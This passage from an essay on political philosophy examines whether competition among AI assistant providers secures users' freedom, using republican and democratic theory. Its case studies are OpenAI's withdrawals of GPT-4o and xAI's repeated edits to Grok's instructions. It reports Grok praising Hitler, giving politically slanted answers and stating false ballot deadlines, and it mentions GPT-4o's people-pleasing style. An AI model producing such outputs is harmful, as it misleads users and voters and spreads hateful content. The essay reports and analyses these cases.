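Republicans' main worry about market pluralism is that a provider can rewrite an AI system's values overnight, for all its users at once, without answering to any of them. Under a theory that relies on exit, those users count as free because they stayed. If a generous company gave the poorer group a free assistant with exactly the values its members wanted, the complaint about money would disappear, but the company could still change the assistant the next day.

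### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) did most to revive this tradition, imagines a slave with a kindly master who never beats him and lets him spend his days as he likes. If freedom is non-interference, or being left alone by other people, this slave has plenty of it. But the master could turn cruel tomorrow, and both of them know it, so the slave has to watch his master's moods and keep him happy. Pettit concludes that freedom is *non-domination*. You are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, even if they never use it.

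Pettit had defined this power in "Freedom as Antipower" (1996). One party dominates another if it can interfere in some of the other's decisions at will and with impunity. The political scientist Robert Taylor explains these terms in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013). To interfere is to make someone's choices worse, more or less intentionally, for instance by coercion or manipulation. People interfere with impunity if neither the victim nor any authority can hold them accountable, and at will if they can do it simply because they please.

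Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. Pettit's example is a friend who keeps the key to your drinks cupboard, and whom you have told to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you demand the key tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you, but on your own instructions. A man who sets up his AI assistant to criticise his business plans makes a similar arrangement. If the company decides for him that he needs criticism, it acts more like the master, even if he does need it.

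The obvious reply is that a slave can't leave and a subscriber can. Two cases from 2025 show how much difference that made.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed its older models from ChatGPT for everyone except subscribers to Pro, the most expensive plan. The removed models included GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Some users called GPT-5 flat, and one compared it to an overworked secretary. Others had used different models for different jobs and could no longer choose between them. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could have GPT-4o back, and that the company would watch usage while it decided how long to keep it.

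In January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI 2026). It said that complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and more settings for warmth, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weak evidence that people no longer cared, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that February, so even 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them campaigned to keep the model under the slogan "#Keep4o", but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

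Business and education customers got better terms than individual subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer. OpenAI also left GPT-4o available to software developers, so a determined user could leave ChatGPT and use the model in another developer's app, but she would still depend on OpenAI to supply it.

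A company can also change a model without retiring it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 February, three days before GPT-4o disappeared, the company altered the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant, a model already in use, without changing its name.

A pluralist can say that the market worked quite well. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI reversed its decision within days and took their complaints into account in later models. It may also have had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing. OpenAI withdrew one especially flattering update in April 2025, and at least nine American lawsuits allege that the model encouraged teenagers to end their lives.

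Republicans can accept all of this and still object that the outcome depended both times on how OpenAI chose to respond to the protest. OpenAI gave way in August and held firm in February, but users had no more right to an answer the first time than the second. Republicans can make this objection without thinking that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o or that users always know best.

### Grok's changing instructions

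Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with its own app that also posts public replies on X, Musk's social network. Its answers shifted several times in 2025 because somebody edited its instructions.

In February it emerged that the newest version of Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it on his own initiative and that the company's code review had missed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change, fixed the problem within hours and began to publish Grok's system instructions.

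The July changes had official backing. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced it was much improved. Its new instructions were not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume the media were biased. On 8 July Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted many of the posts. xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It said a code update had brought back some older instructions, including one to be "maximally based", a far-right term for the opposite of woke. On 15 July xAI restored the instruction about political incorrectness.

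The New York Times asked Grok before and after one of these edits whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The earlier version's answer was that this couldn't be determined without more data, and the later version's answer was the left. The newspaper reported in September that Grok's answers had moved to the right on many issues, often towards Musk's opinions and sometimes shortly after he had objected to an answer.

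Public outrage led xAI to withdraw the July instruction, but only for about a week. The most forceful responses came from governments. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan, a Polish minister said he would refer the company to the European Union, and a contract to give US General Services Administration staff access to Grok fell through. An ordinary user could complain or leave. An advantage of having several providers is that someone who disliked the July version could easily switch to another assistant the same afternoon. But she could do nothing about Grok's public posts, which other people would go on reading.

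The Grok case is clearer evidence of domination than the withdrawal of GPT-4o. A bakery that stops selling rye bread makes some customers' choices worse, but we wouldn't usually say that it interferes with them. Pettit says that context fixes the baseline against which we judge whether someone has made our choices worse. OpenAI could argue that nobody was entitled to GPT-4o forever, so withdrawing it left people no worse off than they had a right to be. But a Grok user who asks about political violence and gets an answer that someone has slanted by changing the chatbot's instructions without her knowledge has suffered something close to manipulation. That counts as interference on Pettit's definition even if she could have used another chatbot.

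### The republican case for exit

Some republicans think competition is the remedy for this kind of power. Adam Smith observed that a tradesman earns his living from a hundred or a thousand customers, so he is somewhat obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one. Likewise, a customer with a hundred tradesmen to choose from is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. Taylor builds on this tradition and thinks republicans should be enthusiastic about competitive markets, whereas Pettit only tolerates them.

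Taylor's main example of an uncompetitive market is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A worker with only one possible employer has to accept low pay and whatever treatment his foreman chooses. If there are many employers and workers can leave easily, a bad employer loses its staff. Taylor argues that a firm in a perfectly competitive market can't interfere at will, because supply and demand set its prices, and can't interfere with impunity, because anyone it overcharges or underpays will go elsewhere. It therefore lacks the power that Pettit defines as domination.

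Pettit had already made a similar point in "Freedom in the Market" (2006). In a well-functioning labour market, he wrote, "no one would depend on any particular master", because a worker who suffered arbitrary interference could move to another job. He argued for limits on property and exchange but didn't regard either as opposed to freedom. For example, one seller can undercut another and take his customers without dominating him, as long as the second seller can cut his own prices in return.

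Taylor also compares competitive markets to a constitution. Pettit wants laws to be general and public, officials' powers to be dispersed, and basic rules to be hard for a majority to change. Competitive prices apply to everybody and are public, and no seller, or even a majority of sellers, can set them. Taylor concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since prices change all the time and nobody deliberates about them. Some readers may also find a market in which everyone is powerless over prices a strange model of freedom. Taylor answers that democracies sometimes choose to leave things to chance, such as when they allocate charter school places by lottery, and that they can endorse a market in the same way while supervising it.

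Taylor's later book, *Exit Left* (2017), applies the argument to marriage, work and people's choice of where to live. It contrasts a "political model" of republicanism, which relies on voting, protest and checks and balances, with an "economic model" that gives people the means to leave. Taylor returns to the example of the drinks cupboard. If dozens of people offered to look after your key, at different prices and with different degrees of strictness, and you could drop any of them, your choices would show what you wanted and the keepers would have a reason to provide it. Voice, he says, would then be "largely superfluous".

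Taylor's argument comes closer to a defence of market pluralism than anything in Nozick, because it answers the complaint about domination on its own terms. It isn't libertarian, though, because Taylor wants the state to break up cartels, tell workers about other jobs, help them pay to move and perhaps give everyone an unconditional basic income. Without such measures, many people could not afford to leave, so competition would not protect them.

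He also has an answer for someone who thinks that any discretion is domination. When you order *omakase* at a sushi restaurant, you let the chef choose your meal, but you expect to benefit, you could have eaten elsewhere, and you both understand the limits on what he will serve. Similarly, someone who subscribes to an assistant accepts that its maker will decide many small things about how it talks. The assistant's minor updates and occasional bad answers need not be arbitrary.

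The July version of Grok probably fails this test, since even people who wanted an irreverent chatbot would not have expected it to admire Hitler. The first withdrawal of GPT-4o is harder to judge. Customers know that software companies replace their products, but many clearly did not expect to lose this one in a day.

### The trouble with having a favourite

Taylor's argument is strongest where sellers offer the same thing. No wheat farmer can overcharge, because buyers can get equally good wheat from another farmer. But market pluralism promises assistants that differ in their values. If one suits you much better than the rest, its maker has some power over you even in a market with many providers. Taylor sees this in the market for nurses, where hospitals that differ in location and safety record gain more control over pay. He says that any degree of market power may create opportunities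 for domination.

A provider has more power over a user when its nearest rival is further from what she wants. Suppose assistants are placed on a scale from 0, always soothing, to 100, always blunt. Maria's ideal is 50, which is where her assistant is now. The nearest rival is at 60, and switching would be as unpleasant for her as using an assistant 5 points from her ideal. She will stay until her assistant is more than 15 points off, so the company can move it anywhere between 35 and 65 without losing her. In general, if *d* is the distance from her ideal to the nearest rival and *c* is how unpleasant switching is for her, measured on the same scale, the company can move its assistant up to *d* + *c* points from her ideal before she leaves.

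More competition reduces *d*. The company could move only 7 points if a rival were at 52, and only 5 if another assistant matched Maria's ideal. Those 5 points don't depend on the number of rivals, because they come from the trouble of switching. The calculation also assumes that Maria notices the change. If the company moves its assistant slowly or hides the instructions, it can go further.

GPT-4o's admirers had plenty of other assistants to choose from, but *d* was large for them because they didn't think any of the others was much like it. So the people who get the most from a pluralist market, because they have found an assistant that fits them unusually well, are also among the most exposed to its provider's decisions. A large group of similar customers reduces the danger, since the provider would lose all of them at once and a rival would have a reason to build a copy. Someone with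 unusual tastes may have neither protection.

Taylor accepts that exit won't always be enough. The political theorist Nien-hê Hsieh argues that workers also need voice, meaning a right to contest decisions inside the firm. Taylor agrees that this may be the best protection where real competition is impossible, but he would keep it as an exception. He argues that strong unions can dominate firms just as employers can dominate workers, and he quotes Pettit's objection that setting one private power against another reduces arbitrary interference but never eliminates it. By Taylor's reasoning, the case for giving users a voice is strongest with the assistants they would find hardest to replace.

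### Dependence and private government

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Their dependence is largely a matter of how hard it would be to leave. He agrees with Taylor, who quotes him on this point, that a market with costless entry and exit would contain no domination. In practice, leaving is far harder for some users than for others, so one provider can dominate some of them and not the rest. OpenAI gave all GPT-4o users the same two weeks' notice, including some who thought of it as a romantic partner.

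On Lovett's view, the slave is a poor comparison for most users, which seems right. The view also implies that the republican objection grows stronger as stored memories and bundled products make it harder to switch providers.

Elizabeth Anderson makes a different argument against relying on exit. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that a firm is a government wherever it can give people orders and punish them for disobeying, and that this government is private if those people have no say in how it rules and no standing to demand that it justify its decisions. Most American workplaces fit this description. She rejects the defense that workers can resign, because the same reasoning would imply that Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians were free to emigrate.

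Her book also helps explain why Smith was so hopeful. Anderson argues that free-market thinking began as an egalitarian cause, from the Levellers in seventeenth-century England to the American Civil War. Its supporters expected markets to free people from masters by letting them work for themselves. Large-scale industry then put most people to work in somebody else's factory. AI has a similar difficulty. An economy in which everyone owned a model would look like the one the Levellers hoped for, but training a leading model takes the resources of a very large company.

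The comparison with government needs some care, because users give the orders, within limits the provider sets, and the worst the provider can usually do is refuse them or close their accounts. Anderson's argument applies better to a clerk whose employer makes her use an assistant, since the employer can discipline her and the provider decides how the assistant assesses her work. For other users, the most useful part of the argument is the idea of standing, because someone who can leave may still have a legitimate complaint that nobody has to hear.

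Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, applies republican ideas to technology companies in *The Digital Republic* (2022). He opposes what he calls market individualism, the view that people can protect themselves through their choices as consumers. He thinks this puts a ridiculous burden on them. Nobody can read all the terms they agree to, and once they have agreed, the company can say that they consented to whatever it does. Refusing one company's terms also does little to change the rules that every company follows. He wants the law to limit companies' power instead of leaving each customer to bargain with a company or avoid it.

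Taylor could reply that the problem is badly informed customers, and that better information would help. The Grok case suggests this is partly true. Once xAI published Grok's instructions, outsiders could read the ones about political incorrectness and the media. But publication didn't stop xAI from removing an instruction and restoring it within a week, and a user who wanted to keep up would have had to check the file every few days.

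### Many small masters, or one large one

Republicans need not want to replace a dozen companies with a single ministry, as a libertarian may suspect. One provider among a dozen certainly has less power than a monopolist. When somebody at xAI tampered with Grok, users of other assistants were unaffected, whereas the same edit to a single official system would have reached everybody. Pettit treats power as a matter of degree, in extent as well as intensity, so republicans have no reason to deny that a dozen masters with limited power are better than one who controls everything.

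But republicans needn't call the result freedom. If a slave could choose a new master every January, he would probably end up with a kinder one, and the masters might compete to be kind, but he would still be a slave. This comparison overstates the republican case, because Maria can leave on any day, use two assistants at once, and take orders from neither. A better comparison might be a tenant who can find another flat but whose landlord may rearrange the furniture while she is out. Being free to move protects her against a landlord who does this often, but it doesn't give her any say about the furniture.

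Nozick argued against the assumption that a democratic government would be different from a provider. His "Tale of the Slave", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts with you as the slave of a brutal master. The master grows kinder, then lets his slaves work where they like if they send him part of their wages, and finally lets all ten thousand of them, including you, vote on what everyone must do. Nozick asks at which step you stopped being a slave. If you never did, a majority that sets AI values for everyone is also a master, and you can't leave it the way you can leave a provider.

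Pettit answers that voting alone was never supposed to be enough. In Mantzavinos's *A dialogue on republicanism*, Pettit and a student at Princeton agree that non-domination first requires a mixed constitution, which keeps any single body from holding unchecked power. Pettit also wants citizens who can and do contest decisions in the courts, the press and the streets. His test in *On the People's Terms* (2012) is whether you can regard a public decision that goes against you as tough luck rather than the work of somebody's alien will. The final stage of Nozick's story fails this test, because the ten thousand may do anything they like to you.

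Few governments would pass this test when setting AI values. Article 4 of the Chinese measures binds every chatbot available to the public, and Chinese users can't vote out the people who wrote it. Trump's order on federal purchases is subject to courts and elections, but he alone signed it, and its view of what counts as ideology is largely his. Lovett fears that a state strong enough to stop every subtle use of economic power might itself become a great source of domination. Susskind shares some of this worry, since he wants the law to intrude no more than necessary.

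A government that chooses what assistants believe is more dangerous than a company that does so, because leaving a country is much harder than leaving a chatbot. But a government can also regulate how companies use their power without choosing any values, just as employment law may require a warning before a dismissal without determining whom companies employ. Republicans have good reason to prefer this second approach, and pluralists have much less reason to fear it.

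### What would count as control

Republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Pettit first argued that interference must track the interests of the people it affects, and later that those people must share control over it. For Lovett, power is arbitrary unless effective, commonly known rules or procedures constrain it. A provider that had to keep to a published standard might satisfy Lovett even if its users had no part in writing the standard, but it would not satisfy Pettit unless they could influence or challenge that standard.

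The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish fall short of both. They tell users what to expect, which is very useful, but the companies can revise them whenever they like. OpenAI can also revise the promise it made when it retired GPT-4o, that it would "always be clear about what's changing and when". Because the company alone interprets and enforces that promise, users still depend on its goodwill.

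A modest republican rule would require providers to announce any significant change to an assistant's values before making it, and to give reasons that refer to a published standard. No single employee could make such a change, which would address Grok's troubles in February and May. Users could complain to someone outside the company's control who could order a remedy. They could also keep the old version for a fixed period, or move their history to a rival. OpenAI has already given some organisations extra time with GPT-4o, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a temporary option to keep certain older models. Keeping old versions available is therefore technically plausible, though offering this to everyone may be expensive.

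Providers would object that they sometimes have to act at once. If xAI had needed to give a month's notice before it changed Grok in July, the praise of Hitler could have continued into August. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs that the company explains afterwards, and companies would be tempted to call every change urgent. A company deserves protection from a regulator who can punish it at will, so the regulator's discretion would need limits too.

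Other republicans would go further. Klein's *Fictitious Freedom* (2017) criticises the revival of republicanism and calls for economic institutions in which no actor can unilaterally impose its will, as a step towards democratic government of the economy. On that view, notice and appeals might not be enough, because the company would still write the standard. Users or workers might need a share in writing it.

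At the other extreme, some users could do without any of these protections. Pettit thinks the best defence against a bad employer is being able to quit and live on an unconditional basic income from the state. The nearest equivalent for an AI user is a decent model on her own computer. Nobody can change that copy without her knowledge, and she needs no one's permission to keep it running. She would have to maintain it herself or trust someone who could, and it would probably be less capable than the leading assistants. But even people who never used such a model could bargain from a stronger position if they knew it was available.

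## The democratic objection that a customer's choice is not self-government

If every user kept a decent model on her own computer and set its values to suit herself, no company could rewrite it, and most of the republican complaint would disappear. Democratic critics would still object that people who choose their assistants separately do not choose the combined effect of everybody's choices, though they all have to live with it.

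The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some effects of AI values are shared, because they influence what the public takes as fact, how citizens argue and what children learn.
2. No private choice settles a shared matter. A person who picks an assistant decides only what she will hear.
3. People who must live with a shared outcome should have an equal say in it.
4. Therefore leaving these effects to the market is a collective decision that nobody made, and it isn't self-government.

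A parent who orders a science curriculum without evolution for one child at home affects hardly anyone else. If a quarter of the parents in a state do it, then in fifteen years everyone there will share juries, school boards and elections with adults who learned biology without evolution. No family has injured anyone, unlike the physician who hides an error from a patient. But together their choices have changed the state's public, and no one had a say in the change as a whole.

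Sensible choices can also add up to a result that nobody wants. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 voters can choose between an assistant that tells them what they like to hear about local politics and one that also gives them the other side. The agreeable assistant is worth 3 points more to its user. But each person who uses it makes it a little harder for the town to settle anything, which takes 0.01 points from every voter, including that person. Whatever the others do, any one voter gains 2.99 points by choosing the agreeable assistant. If all 1,000 choose it, each gains 3 points and loses 10, so everyone is 7 points worse off than if nobody had.

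The same problem arises whenever a person gains more from her choice than that choice alone harms her, but less than she would be harmed if everyone chose the same way. The voters could solve it by agreeing on a rule, but not by shopping more carefully. The numbers are invented, though, and nobody knows how much agreeable assistants harm a public.

### Consumers and citizens

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry about the internet. He feared the "Daily Me", the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's name for a news service that gives each reader only what suits her. In his review, *Information Cocoons*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel explains that Sunstein contrasts two reasons for valuing free expression. *Consumer sovereignty* protects each person's right to say and hear what she wants, but gives nobody a right to be heard. *Political sovereignty* requires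 a public forum that everyone can use, even if speakers impose on people who would rather not listen.

Consumer sovereignty and political sovereignty both rule out censorship, but only political sovereignty explains why American constitutional law keeps streets and parks open to protesters, even if they annoy people on their way to work. According to *Disease and Cure?*, another review, Sunstein distinguishes citizens, who have duties, from consumers, who have wants. A 2017 *New Statesman* review of his later book on social media traces his inspiration to Jane Jacobs, who wrote about how chance encounters on city pavements benefit democracy.

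Sunstein's evidence comes mostly from people talking to one another. In a talk the Carnegie Council published as *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), he describes gathering liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The researchers excluded anyone whose opinion of Vice President Dick Cheney didn't fit their group's expected politics. The views people gave anonymously afterward showed that Boulder had moved left, Colorado Springs had moved right, and people in each group disagreed with one another less than before.

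Sunstein gives three explanations. A like-minded group hears more arguments for its own side. People who are unsure avoid extremes, but grow more confident when others agree with them. People also like to be a little ahead of their group in the direction it approves of, so they shift further when they find that everyone else is as committed as they are.

An assistant could reproduce the first two effects by itself, since it can supply any number of arguments and agree with all of them. The third needs a group to compare oneself with. Sunstein's study therefore gives some reason to worry about assistants that always agree with their users, but it doesn't measure the effect of such assistants.

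Another of his examples suggests that a little disagreement can have a large effect. Republican-appointed appeal judges sided with environmental groups about 20 per cent of the time when they sat with two other Republican appointees, and much more often when at least one colleague was a Democratic appointee. A user who chooses an assistant because it shares her politics gives up the kind of disagreement that such a colleague provides.

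What customers choose depends partly on what they have been used to, which is a problem for pluralists who may reply that people who want agreement should be able to have it. *Democratic Time*, Jay Rosen's response to Sunstein, gives the example of Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's corrupt intelligence chief, who bribed and threatened the national broadcasters to keep politics off the air. They showed game shows, soap operas and sport instead. The state could then point to the public's taste for entertainment as a reason not to broadcast political debate. This is good evidence that popular choice can reflect what is on offer, but libertarians can use the story too, because it was a government that limited what was on offer.

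Nagel thinks Sunstein is too alarmed. He says most people are not "control freaks". They are curious about things they didn't choose and want to know what other people know, so consumer demand will itself create a public space. If he is right, the agreeable assistant in the town is worth much less than 3 points to most voters, and many would pick the other assistant without any rule.

Nagel also has an objection that doesn't depend on predicting what people will want. He holds that the freedom to hear or read what one likes is part of a person's sovereignty over herself, "something the collective will has no right of control over". This is a strong argument against forbidding anyone to use a partisan assistant, but a weaker one against rules about an assistant's default answers, since a user who can change the default keeps her freedom. Nagel worries about the power a few newspapers have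 to decide what educated people will hear about. A few AI providers could have the same power, though he would not want the state to take a significant part in exercising it.

### People who leave stop complaining

Hirschman's theory of exit and voice began with the puzzle of why Nigeria's railways got worse when lorries started to compete with them. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his explanation. The customers most likely to complain were firms with cargo to ship, and they quickly moved to lorries. The railways' managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidized the railways.

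Hirschman feared the same for American public schools. If the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private schools, the public schools would lose the people "most motivated and determined to put up a fight" (quoted in George Fox University's *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*). *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (Labaree, 2021) summarises the argument that an organisation people can leave too easily may fail before it has time to correct itself, while people who find it hard to leave are more likely to stay and fight.

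The protests over GPT-4o fit this pattern. If ten companies had sold close copies of the model, the people who campaigned to keep it would have been better served, but they would probably have switched without protesting.

That needn't trouble a pluralist if it affected only those users, because they would have had what they wanted. The railways' managers could ignore departing customers because the state covered the losses, whereas a private company that loses enough subscribers has to change or close. Hirschman's point matters more when an assistant affects people who don't use it. If everyone who disliked Grok's posts in July 2025 had left X, the people who stayed would have seen the same posts with fewer critics to answer them.

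A company also learns very little from a cancelled subscription, because it can't tell whether the customer objected to its politics, price or speed. Milton Friedman argued that school vouchers would let parents express their views directly, by moving their children. Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might naively think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

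NEPC's *Disloyalty Is the Norm* applies Hirschman's terms to a study of how White parents in Washington, D.C., choose schools, and concludes that choice undermines voice. The study covers one group of parents in one city, and schools give parents more voice than AI companies give users. A parent can go to a meeting or vote for a school board, but a chatbot subscriber has few such channels, so being able to leave easily can't take much voice away from her. Supporters of democracy who want users to have a voice would have to create most of it.

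Making it harder to leave would be a bad way to get people to campaign for changes, because people who dislike an assistant can also stay and say nothing. Maria, whose assistant can move 15 points from her ideal before she switches, may find a change of 10 points annoying but not worth a campaign. If leaving became a little harder, more people would most likely put up with what they have.

### Nozick's second thoughts

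Nozick came to share part of the democratic objection. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that his earlier libertarian position now seemed to him "seriously inadequate" and had neglected what people express when they act together through government. Citizens sometimes want to mark a problem as important and show their solidarity, and official action does this in a way that separate private actions don't.

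A war memorial paid for by a rich donor may look just like one that a town's residents voted to build and paid for with their taxes, but only the second is the town's own tribute. Similarly, every AI company might choose to give accurate information about how to vote. A law requiring it might not change the answers, but it would be the country's own declaration that every citizen's vote matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* connects Nozick's change of mind to his idea of *symbolic utility*, the value an act has because of what it stands for.

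This argument is easier to accept when nearly everyone agrees with the message. Nozick accepted that if a majority wants to express its concern jointly, those who disagree have to take part to some extent. But Trump's order on federal AI also expresses the values of many of his voters, and people who regard systemic racism as an established finding won't feel that it represents them. We can't use an argument from shared meaning to decide which side's message the law should express.

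Nozick retracted less than people often suppose. In 1997 he said he had expressed "reservations about some of the views" in the 1974 book, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* record, but he never worked out a replacement for those views. The writer Julian Sanchez disputes the popular impression that Nozick gave up libertarianism altogether, citing his last book, *Invariances* (2001), as evidence that he still held part of his old position.

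His doubts also don't undermine his main reasons for having many communities. He objected that the minimal state left something unexpressed, but it can still be true that no single way of life suits everyone and that people find better ones by trying them out. The 1989 essay extends that idea to politics. Each party pursues its own goals too far, so voters replace it with another that cares about what the first neglected. Nozick preferred this zigzag to permanently adopting any political principles yet worked out, presumably including his own. A country could likewise change its rules about AI when voters got tired of them, but only if the rules are ones that voters can change.

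### What voting leaves out

If 60 per cent of voters decide that every assistant must treat some religious claim as false, the other 40 per cent are left with an assistant they object to and no legal alternative, and their votes had no effect on the result. In a market they could have had their own assistant. According to the objection's third premise, everyone would have an equal say, but on many questions an equal say gives the losers nothing, and a majority that controls the answers could impose an official ideology.

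Even voters on the winning side have little individual control. In The Week's *The case for empowering Americans to vote with their feet*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin describes individual voters as nearly powerless because one ballot is so unlikely to decide anything. He wants people to be able to escape laws they dislike by moving. Switching AI assistants is much easier than moving house, so his argument is stronger for AI than for state laws, as long as the user wants to change only her own assistant.

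Mark Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, goes further and argues that exit is a democratic power in its own right, which should be as central to the design of democracy as votes and voice. Exit takes little effort, and it most helps people nobody listens to. A night-shift cleaner may have no time for public meetings and no confidence in speaking at them, but she can cancel a subscription on the bus. If enough people like her can leave, those in charge have a reason to ask what they want.

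This is a good reply to anyone who thinks democracy is only about meetings and ballots. But Warren starts from the idea that democracy should include people in making the collective decisions that potentially affect them, and he wants exit to work alongside other democratic devices. When the cleaner cancels, she no longer hears the assistant, but she still lives and votes among people who do, and cancelling gives her almost no say over what the public believes.

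Kukathas rejects the objection's premise that there is a public that must decide things together. In "Liberalism and Multiculturalism" (1998), he argues that a liberal society has no collective project. On this view, two communities that disagree about history have no problem to solve unless one attacks the other.

That is plausible for communities that share little except a border. Citizens of one country share a government, which taxes them all and may send any of them to war, so they need some common basis for judging it. Kukathas could answer that this is a reason to have less government. If the state did almost nothing, people would have much less reason to care what their neighbours believed about it. But market pluralists want to apply their idea to countries with large governments, and while those governments last, citizens will still have reason to care what other voters believe.

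Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as a single system: "free markets, governed democratically to fix market failures." This weakens the claim that no one decided to leave AI values to the market. A legislature can consider the matter, leave it to providers and users, and reverse itself if the results are bad. The objection still applies where the legislature has never considered the matter.

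One of their arguments concerns public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Imagine a ruler with $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If she needs 10,000 supporters, she can give each of them $100,000. If she needs 20 million, she can give each only $50, so she would do better to spend the money on clean water or good schools if these are worth more than $50 to each supporter. Democratic leaders need many supporters, so they tend to provide public goods.

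A well-informed public looks like a public good, since one person's knowledge leaves as much for everybody else. But a leader has much less reason to supply accurate information about her own record than to supply clean water, because the information could show voters that she has lied to them. We therefore can't rely on the theory to predict that she will supply it.

Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects mistakes. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, without knowing in advance which policy is best. But they can't do this if their AI assistants keep telling them that things are going well. Part of the case for democratic control of markets therefore assumes that the market hasn't already damaged voters' judgment.

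Goldstein and Salib mention protecting minorities through voting rules that balance majorities against smaller groups, as in the US Senate, and through rights that ordinary laws can't remove, as in the Bill of Rights. Such a right could cover building and using a partisan assistant. The 40 per cent who lost the vote about religion would then keep their assistant, while the majority could still set rules for public services or for general-purpose assistants.

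### How an assistant should answer election questions

In the summer of 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the ballot deadline for the presidential election had already passed in nine American states. Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok, but copies of its answer reached many people who had never chosen Grok. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, wrote an open letter to Musk, and xAI changed Grok to direct people with election questions to the government site Vote.gov. Google had Gemini decline many questions about elections that year.

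Market choice, legislation and a citizens' assembly would treat such questions differently. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The table gives the most likely results in each case.

| A user asks | Market choice | Legislation | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must I register to vote? | Each provider decides how carefully to check | A duty to give the official date | The same duty, perhaps with clearer wording |
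| Did the losing candidate really win? | Different answers for users with different loyalties | A required answer, written by the winning side | A default that gives the official result and lets users ask for the objections |
| Whom should I vote for? | Some assistants advise, some refuse and some campaign | Disclosure of who pays, or a rule requiring balance | A default that compares candidates on issues the user names |

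The registration date is the easiest question. Almost nobody wants an assistant with an unusual opinion about it, so variety has no value. Competition gives providers a reason to get the date right, but a misled user may discover the error only after the deadline, when switching providers won't help. A legislature can require assistants to give the official date without taking sides. An assembly would probably agree, so there is little reason to convene one.

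The objection is strongest when an election result is disputed. A user who gets ill because her assistant recommended the wrong drug has a reason to complain, but if it falsely tells her that her party won, she may never suffer for the mistake, because her own vote was so unlikely to matter. Somin uses that fact against elections, but it also weakens the case for the market. The user has little personal reason to pay for the truth and may value a comforting answer more. If millions of people make the same choice, the losing side may refuse to accept a fair result, and people who chose accurate assistants will suffer too.

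Legislation could make this worse. The people who write the law have just won the election, and a government that had cheated would have a strong reason to require assistants to say that it hadn't. A narrower rule might require general-purpose assistants to report the certified result and any court rulings, but not to call the result fair, which would leave other providers free to argue that it wasn't. This rule wouldn't help much where the government controls the courts and election officials.

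A citizens' assembly has less to gain from any particular answer, since its members go home when it finishes. It also differs from Sunstein's groups in Colorado, because a random sample of a divided country would contain opposed views, and Nagel reports that in the studies Sunstein cites, people with opposed views tend to move towards the centre when they talk. But whoever chooses the experts and the questions can influence the outcome, and voters can't remove the members afterwards. Its recommendations have authority only if a legislature or the providers accept them. An assembly that met before an election would be harder to accuse of helping the winner, because nobody would yet know which side would lose.

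The market works best for advice on whom to vote for. Newspapers have long endorsed candidates, and a user who picks a socialist or conservative assistant for its advice is doing much the same as a newspaper's readers. A rule requiring balance might lead AI providers to avoid political questions. American regulators once required broadcasters to cover public issues and give opponents time to respond, and according to Nagel, the networks avoided controversial subjects so that they wouldn't have to air the other side. This is more plausible because Google restricted Gemini's election answers even without such a law.

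An assembly could still usefully choose how a general-purpose assistant should answer people who haven't said what kind of advice they want. Many people never change a default, so a company that sets one affects far more voters than a newspaper that endorses a candidate to its own readers. Anyone who wanted a campaigning assistant could choose one, knowing that it was campaigning.

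## How much government a fair market in AI values would need

The critics' remedies, which are default answers set by an assembly, notice before an assistant changes, and subsidies for poorer users, would all need more government than Nozick's minimal state. Market pluralists also accept some rules. The fifth premise of their argument is that a few common rules, which don't impose contested values, are enough to keep providers' values varied, let users compare and leave providers, and protect outsiders. The critics' remedies raise the question of whether so few rules would be enough.

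Bader's discussion of Nozick suggests that a ban on gambling imposes a contested value because it denies gamblers the town they would like best. By the same reasoning, a rule about AI imposes a contested value if it rules out an assistant that somebody would choose for herself.

### Helping people compare and leave

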